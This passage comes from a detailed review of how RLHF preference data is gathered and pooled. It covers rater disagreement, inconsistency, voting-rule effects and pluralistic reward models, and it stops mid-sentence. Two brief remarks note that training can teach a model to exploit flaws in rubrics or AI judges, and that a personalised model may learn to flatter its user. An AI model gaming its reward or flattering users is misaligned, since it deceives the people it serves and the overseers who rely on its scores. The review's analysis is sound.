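Neither measure shows how disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters drawn at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They would also agree 73% of the time if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a random rater's choice about 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

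Real reward models come fairly close to these limits. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups, holding out the fifth each time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. They therefore predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have.

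### Agreement after filtering

Recent datasets report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a κ of 0.890, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people. But the researchers calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments. They dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

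Filtering sharply raised the agreement between raters in an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). For the raw judgments, κ was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs with the widest spread raised it to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average judgment was close to a tie raised it to 0.878.

Such filtering can create agreement where there is none. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar choices always produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but the reported 0.890 is still a poor measure of how often people agree. The filtered data may nevertheless train a better reward model, because the remaining labels are clearer.

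Checks by a data vendor can also raise measured agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review every rating. Reviewers may have caught careless mistakes, but they may also have replaced some raters' standards with the vendor's.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgments from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 judgments that its publishers had filtered out. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing several per pair.

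| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Raters favour longer answers on average, but many prefer shorter ones.

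Unclear prompts are easier to deal with. One user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Either could be what the user wanted. A rater who could ask the user would probably choose easily, and a model could also ask.

Errors in an answer cause disagreement when some raters miss them or consider them unimportant. Zhang and colleagues had no separate category for errors by raters. If someone clicked at random between a long answer and a short one, the disagreement would look like a difference of opinion about length. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without interviewing the raters, so they may have underestimated carelessness. They also worked from small samples. When three of them independently classified 50 pairs from each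 dataset, their agreement (κ) was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three can rate consistently, so showing them the same answers again would not reveal the problem. A developer would have to interview them or analyse how different groups use the scale.

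Asking narrower questions reduces this kind of disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, but only 61.7% when giving one verdict on both. A combined verdict can divide raters who see the same virtues and faults but disagree about which matter most.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, found a larger difference: seven human raters agreed on the better answer 62.1% of the time, but on single qualities, such as which answer was more specific, they agreed 92.3% of the time. The study used only 23 cases, and the researchers had picked 21 of them because language models disagreed about the winner. Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern. Nineteen models split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better, although all 19 judged the same answer more specific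 and nearly all judged the other more insightful.

A developer can rewrite an unclear prompt, define "helpful" more precisely or check for errors, but none of this will settle whether a reader should prefer an answer of 53 words or one of 356. Reward models often fail to reflect such disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two answers about as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when the researchers trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice.

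### Whether background explains disagreement

Some datasets record who the raters are so that researchers can compare groups. DICES, one of the datasets surveyed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), pairs safety judgments of chatbot conversations with the raters' gender, age, ethnicity and education. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbots' answers to sensitive and ordinary questions, and it keeps each person's scores separate so that researchers can also study individuals.

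Raters' backgrounds explain only a small part of the variation in some judgments. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Ratings tended to be higher among people who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people.

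Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27.3%. These traits are therefore a poor guide to how one person will rate one prompt. Li and colleagues argue that the traits still have a systematic effect, and that they could never explain much because most of the variation was between prompts.

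*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports differences that look larger. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be contentious.

| Group and comparison | Difference in rating |
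|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotyped |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | about 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black compared with White participants | 44% more emotionally aware, 58% more sensitive |
| People aged 51–60 compared with 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

These percentages come from a regression of ratings on a five-point scale and probably describe changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, a man has about a 45% chance of rating an answer's toxicity above a certain level when a comparable woman has a 50% chance. A Black participant has about a 59% chance of rating its emotional awareness above a certain level when a comparable White participant has a 50% chance.

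People within each group also disagreed. On toxicity, agreement corrected for chance was 0.38 both among women and among men. Among the other groups it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. The ratings from a panel with the right proportion of each group would therefore still depend on which members it included.

### How these differences change a trained model

Ali and colleagues also tested whether such differences affect a trained model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about as large. Training on women's ratings made models about 3.5 points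 less toxic than training on men's.

These scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. They show that the choice of raters can change a model, but not that one group's ratings are better for teaching emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed a model less. The participants did not score the finished models, and each group might have preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

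The method of combining conflicting ratings had a larger effect. Every answer had at least two raters, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity data and measured how much less toxic each model was than the untrained one.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
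| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rating only | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating worked 53% better than keeping only the majority's. But the versions of the data they compared also differ in size. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, and requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 answers, which alone could explain why that version did so badly. Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, with no more than a third as many labels. An average also preserves some of the strength of a minority's objection, which a majority vote discards.

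They measured toxicity, but a less toxic model does not necessarily represent more people's views. The next section takes up the separate question of how pooling affects minorities.

### Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting

A split vote can mean that raters have lasting differences in taste or that each rater is inconsistent. Researchers can tell these apart only by showing a rater the same item again, and few datasets include such repeats.

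Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated the same reply to the same message more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of whether people may bury a geocache.

Ghafouri and colleagues connect this with a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. People who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no real opinion but answered to be cooperative. The researchers call such responses non-attitudes. They also draw on later work showing that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever stands out at the time.

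They found 44 cases in which a person had scored an identical answer by the same model to the same prompt and the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified them as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no real preference behind the score | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
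| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so unsurprisingly all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes. Some changes in score could also be reasonable, since a person might score the same greeting differently beside a rude reply than beside a wittier one.

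The 44 cases also cannot show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The larger set they started from, 683 pairs of nearly identical items, is a better guide. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (19.9%).

Ghafouri and colleagues also write that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which fits poorly with 19.9%. The higher figure is similar to the results of a wider check in their appendix, which covered 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. Most of these pairs probably had different answers, which even a perfectly consistent rater would often score differently.

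### The effect of wording

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings and judged three of them equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two harm ratings for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

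This is striking evidence that wording can change a person's judgment, but three pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Another of the three is about finding weaknesses in an app. One version includes the words "without exploiting them", while the other omits them and requests detailed steps. Someone who rates the second as more harmful may simply have noticed that difference.

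### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated more consistently also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not fix the inconsistency by recruiting from particular groups.

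Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on about 11% of prompts, although the paper's best-known figure for this is 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure appears to combine the two, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

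Careful raters may also appear inconsistent on this measure, because Li and colleagues wrote prompts with different levels of harm. A person who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will look consistent, while one who distinguishes a request for safety information from a request for instructions will look less so. This could explain why the apparently consistent raters were stricter. Repeated items would be a better test, because identical items should get the same rating.

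One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that inconsistencies cancel out when developers average many ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found some support for this: taking the most common of three raters' choices raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging cannot remove errors that lean in one direction, and inconsistent people seem to rate more leniently. Their reply depends on how well they measured inconsistency.

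The researchers argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and the inconsistency depended on the content and wording. They accept that more elaborate statistical models could account for unreliable raters, but argue that different kinds of rater response need different treatment. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. The researchers would exclude a random score for a greeting, or give it less weight, because it doesn't reflect a preference.

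Cost is a less serious obstacle, at least for simple checks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 rating project. The repeated items would identify very erratic raters but could not show whether they had no opinion or formed a new one each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. Stiennon and colleagues had tried a related approach, leaving out raters who agreed less with others, and found that it did not help. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use. Their examples come from scores on a 100-point scale, and raters may be much more consistent when choosing between two clearly different answers.

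### Fatigue, distress and shifting standards

Raters' standards might also drift as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing material could change what raters reward. Someone who has spent weeks labelling violent content might come to prefer warmer, more reassuring answers. This could happen if vendors move workers between safety labelling and ordinary comparisons, or if the comparisons themselves contain distressing conversations.

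They let the score in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the rater's state, s. The probability of preferring A to B then becomes σ(r_A(s) − r_B(s)), and the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which raters worked. More data would not remove the effect of rater state if working conditions shifted most raters' preferences in the same direction.

Training could then amplify even a modest shift. If half the choices come from rested raters, who pick the warmer of two answers 50% of the time, and half from distressed raters, who pick it 60% of the time, the overall rate is 55%. Training at β = 0.1 could raise that to 88%. High agreement among raters would not rule out such a shift, because raters working under the same conditions might make the same error.

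This is still a hypothesis. The September 2026 version of the paper sets out five predictions, a way to audit models and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is much less about people who compare answers. Public preference data also rarely include how long a rater had been working, what they had seen before or whether they had taken a break.

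Their proposed audit looks for unusually early and intense emotional validation in models' answers. Finding it would not reveal the cause, since rested raters who like agreeable answers could teach a model the same habit. A vendor could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift and randomly assigning some raters to distressing material in between. It would need to consider whether this was fair to the raters.

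## What happens when conflicting preferences are pooled

When raters disagree, a reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training it amounts to holding a vote. The usual training formula ranks answers by how often, on average, raters prefer them to the other answers. An answer can therefore get the top score even if most raters prefer a particular alternative.

### How the vote works

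Suppose a model writes a short answer (A), a medium one (B) and a long one (C) to the same question. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer shorter answers and rank them A, B, C. The other 45 like the medium answer best but would rather read too much than too little, so they rank the answers B, C, A. All the raters are consistent and careful. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
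|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (medium) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (long) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

When raters disagree, a reward model can give answer B the highest score even if answer A beats both its rivals in head-to-head comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater was, standard training ranks answers by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

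*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the answer with the highest average win rate against its opponents also gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and raising an answer's score raises its predicted chances against every opponent. In the example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C. These scores predict that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the error. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing B about 200 times as often as A.

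If the developer removes C, A wins 55 to 45 and gets the higher score, although no rater has changed their mind. Including long answers in the comparisons can therefore make a model's answers longer even when most raters want short ones.

The proof assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, have unlimited data and let every answer take any score. With unequal sampling, answers that come up more often count for more in the average. If A and B come up equally often, A stays ahead as long as C makes up less than 10% of the answers. Language models tend to write many slightly different versions of the same answer, which can change which answer leads. With ten versions each of A and B, A leads if there is one version of C, but B leads if there are three. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though the developer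 must decide which answers count as similar.

A reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same network scores them all. Researchers have proved that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. This can happen when other comparisons have more influence on the model's parameters.

### Compromise and strength of feeling

B may still be a reasonable choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of raters rank A last. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, and critics object that it therefore favours bland ones. A competent but forgettable poem can score higher than one that many raters love and many others dislike.

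Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win against other answers. That rule would put A first, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can change which answer the model learns to write.

Neither rule accounts for how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose these users are 80% of the total, and the information lowers their satisfaction by one point each but raises the other users' satisfaction by 20 points each. Mentioning the grant would then raise average satisfaction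 by 3.2 points. But the comparisons show only an 80 to 20 vote against mentioning it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

Pooling works better when disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks answers by average satisfaction. They also suggest that giving extreme feelings less weight may help, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

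The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 raters who want brevity claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 54.5% and A would win. Contractors have little to gain from organising this, but users might have more to gain if their votes train a product they rely on.

### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting rule would not solve every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

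- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the condition about pairs, since removing C reversed the order of A and B. Majority voting satisfies that condition but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three poems X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of raters then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can represent this cycle, and the best fit gives all three poems the same score.

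Arrow's theorem does not apply to every disagreement. With only two answers, a majority vote meets all the conditions. It also works for longer lists if raters differ along a single dimension, for example if each has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. The example with A, B and C fits this description. Majority voting would have ranked them A, B, C without contradiction, so Arrow's theorem cannot explain why B came first. That result came from fitting one set of scores to all the comparisons.

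Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time over any other policy's, without giving each answer a single score. This policy always writes A in the length example and writes each poem a third of the time in the poem example.

### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but developers might settle for a model that satisfies people well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a method can fall short of the best possible average. They assume that each answer would give each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1, and that users choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a user picks the more satisfying answer more reliably when the difference in their own satisfaction is larger. A method's distortion is the best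 possible average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the average satisfaction they could have had.

Suppose 20% of users love an unusual answer, which gives them a satisfaction of 1, and get nothing from several ordinary answers. The other 80% get 0.1 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the unusual one. The unusual answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each ordinary answer. Suppose also that someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The minority then nearly always votes for the unusual answer, while the majority, whose preference is weak, votes against it only 62% of the time. When the votes are pooled, the unusual answer ties with each ordinary one. The ordinary answers also tie with one another, so if each user makes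 only one comparison, the data don't show which answer is unusual.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

Here k measures how strongly a difference in satisfaction affects users' choices. The limit is 1.08 for k = 1, about 2.5 for k = 5 (as in the example), and about 5 for k = 10. It rises because choices become more reliable as k grows, and perfectly reliable choices would reveal nothing about how much people care.

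Nash learning achieves this limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high when k is large, and it can grow exponentially with k when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the policy can give. This gives developers another reason to compare answers from the current model, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion can be when they do.

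All of these are constructed worst cases. They show what a developer can't rule out from comparisons alone, but typical losses may be much smaller.

### Why one perfect rater may not be enough

Comparisons can mislead even when nobody disagrees. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume unlimited, error-free comparisons based on a single standard of quality. They treat users' requests as the voters and the ways of answering that a model learned in pretraining as the candidates. The model has far fewer ways of answering than there are requests, and it can't always pick the one that suits a request.

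The table gives an example of the same form as theirs. A model that can't distinguish three requests has to answer them all in the same style.

| Style | Value for request 1 | Value for request 2 | Value for request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Technical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The plain style is the best choice overall, though it doesn't come first for any single request. It wins three of its six comparisons, while the playful style wins four, so RLHF would select the playful style. If the plain style were worth only 0.1 for each request, it would be the worst choice, but the result of each comparison would stay the same. A method that uses only comparisons therefore can't distinguish the case where the plain style is best from the case where it is worst.

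Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for any starting model and any training method. There is always some standard of quality by which the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of ways of answering. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no method using only comparisons can always select the most preferred model, because comparisons don't show how much a gain on one prompt should count against a loss on another.

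One objection is that raters' inconsistency can reveal how strongly they feel. If they prefer one answer to its alternative 95% of the time, they probably care more about that choice than about one they make 55% of the time. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers mostly can't check whether inconsistency follows the assumed formula. They also prove that the problem remains under another plausible formula.

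One group of researchers suspects that preference comparisons discourage cautious habits, such as checking one's work, which help on difficult problems but seem unnecessary on easy ones. They tested this on 50 questions by asking Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as a rater and choose between two correct answers. It usually chose the one that did not backtrack. They did not repeat the test with people.

A small number of ratings could greatly reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a fixed limit, using a number of ratings that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Raters might flag very poor answers or say how much better one answer is than another. Many developers already collect such judgments but don't train on them.

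Developers could also ask each rater for more than one comparison and record which rater made each one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater in the population and how common each type is.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. An answer everyone finds acceptable would get a narrow range, and a divisive answer would get a wide one. Developers can then examine the divisive answers or make the policy avoid them.

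The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward models' training data did not show which. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of the range. With the lower score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a policy with either reward model.

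Judging an answer by the bottom of its range of scores makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject it. But this could harm a model's taste, because an original poem that some raters dislike would score below a dull one that nobody minds.

A simpler approach keeps one score per response but brings the scores closer together when judges disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, added a margin to the training loss, as Meta had done for Llama 2, and made it larger when judges agreed. New human judgments would have cost too much, so they had a Llama model judge each training pair ten times. For the test, three people estimated how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for questions with several good answers, such as the best season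 of the year, and stayed at 0.80 for questions with one right answer. The gain is small, and both the training labels and the test rely on guesses about what other people would prefer.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Another approach is to train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. They then retrain each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, they find the group with the lowest reward and train the policy to raise that group's reward.

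The first experiment showed what happens to a single reward model when one group of raters outnumbers the other. GPT-4 simulated all the raters, with instructions that gave the two groups different preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a majority of only two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance. In the same setting, GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the untuned model on 50 prompts. With a ten-to-one majority, the policy trained with ordinary RLHF won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The policy trained with the new method won 57.5% and 60.0%, respectively. The majority lost nothing here, but the two groups' preferences may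 have been easy to combine. When one group wants short answers and the other wants long ones, at least one group has to compromise.

*MPO* (2025) points out that the method also requires several reward models, which makes it expensive, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. It is also hard to tell which group is worst served, because scores are only relative. A 2 from one group's reward model need not mean more satisfaction than a 1 from another's. The developer has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine whom the method protects. A very small group with extreme demands could also steer the policy for everyone.

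### Different answers for different users

If a developer knows something about the user, it doesn't have to give everyone the same kind of answer. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorted raters' judgments into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. Average accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with three, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. The 60 raters were simulated, with 20 each programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Because the three groups were the same size, the result is weak evidence for the paper's claim that majorities dominate reward models. The single model was also easy to beat, since it was less accurate than guessing.

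Users often belong to several groups whose preferences may conflict, such as beginners in programming and experts in law. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. Within each group, no fixed mixture of answers should be clearly more popular than the policy's answers to that group's members.

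One test of the method used people's real ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which serves everyone from the same mixture. This means the group got about 93% of the satisfaction its own best fixed mixture would have given, instead of 78%. Distortion fell in every group examined, and also in a second test with ratings generated by a language model. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing, where the number of possible answers is practically unlimited.

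Grouping users helps only if the groups are based on something that predicts their preferences. Raters' traits explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, so grouping users by such traits might help little. A user's own past choices would probably be more informative. The developer could train a separate reward model for each user, but a new user would have supplied few comparisons to train it on. The developer would also have to store more data about each person, and a model that learns what one user likes may learn to flatter that user.

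### Offering several answers

Sometimes a model can satisfy people who disagree by giving more than one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A good answer can mention both dates, but a reward model trained to pick a single winner may lead the policy to give only one.

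In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many of the answers as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges, so picking one winner would discard at least one answer that most of the judges found acceptable.

This percentage doesn't show that the judges shared distinct points of view, although the paper suggests it does. The judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more acceptable answers. Their written reasons, some of which drew on local customs or practical concerns, are better evidence. The study does show that a forced choice can hide how many answers people would accept.

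Offering alternatives has its own drawbacks. Two drafts of a wedding speech are useful, but users would soon tire of getting two versions of every email. Alternatives also make answers longer, which some readers dislike. Nash learning does not solve this, because a policy that mixes answers still gives each user only one, chosen at random. A model could instead ask users what they want, but only when their reply is worth the extra step.

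### Whose judgment should count

Choosing among these methods partly means choosing whom the model should serve. In the length example, a majority vote selects A, and a rule that protects the worst-served group would probably select B. Data cannot settle which is fairer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to choose who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. Until developers do so openly, they leave part of the choice to the training formula.

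The philosopher Steve Coyne asks why raters' judgments should count at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider.
- **Evidence:** raters help the developer find out something, such as whether an answer is accurate or what the public considers offensive.
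- **Authority:** raters have a right to decide, because they represent the people whom the model affects.

How a developer handles disagreement depends on the role it gives raters. If it wants them to extend its own judgment, it can treat disagreement as error and dismiss raters who often disagree with it. If it wants evidence of what the public prefers, a 55 to 45 split is the finding, and reducing it to one label hides how closely people were divided. If raters have the authority to decide, a majority vote may be fair even to those who lose, especially if they have a chance to win on other questions.

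Coyne classifies InstructGPT as "extension" because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and preferred raters who agreed with them. Anthropic's early work, which left the meaning of "helpful" largely to crowdworkers, is closer to "evidence". Raters told only to reward helpful answers may not know which role they have. Some may try to guess the company's view while others give their own, which could be one reason they agree so little.

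Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different qualities of a model's answers, with a separate panel and procedure for each. For medical doses, developers need evidence from people who know the facts. For political controversies, he favours giving authority to a representative group. He would leave style mostly to the developer, because he thinks no tone is objectively correct and the company has a right to choose its product's style. Raters might still supply evidence of what customers like.

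That is a sensible starting point for emojis or an excited tone. It is less convincing for length and vocabulary, which can determine whether a child or someone with limited English can use an answer at all, and so give those readers a stronger claim to be heard. Coyne's proposal also leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other when, for example, the plainest wording is slightly less accurate. He accepts this and suggests asking again who should decide such conflicts.

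To have authority in Coyne's sense, raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to accept their decisions even when it disagreed. OpenAI's screened and supervised InstructGPT panel met neither condition. Coyne warns that a company might present its raters as independent while keeping control of the result, and so appear to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is still its own.

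## Rubrics, expert panels and AI judges

Developers can score a model's answers using a written rubric, a panel of experts or another language model, instead of asking a general panel which answer it prefers. They often combine these methods. A rubric makes the standard visible and an AI judge costs very little, but training can teach a model to exploit flaws in either. AI judges also tend to give high scores to prose that experts criticize.

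### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric for the moon-landing prompt might have three criteria: the answer should use words a six-year-old knows, say that people landed on the moon, and tell the events as a story. The developer gives each criterion a weight, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is then:

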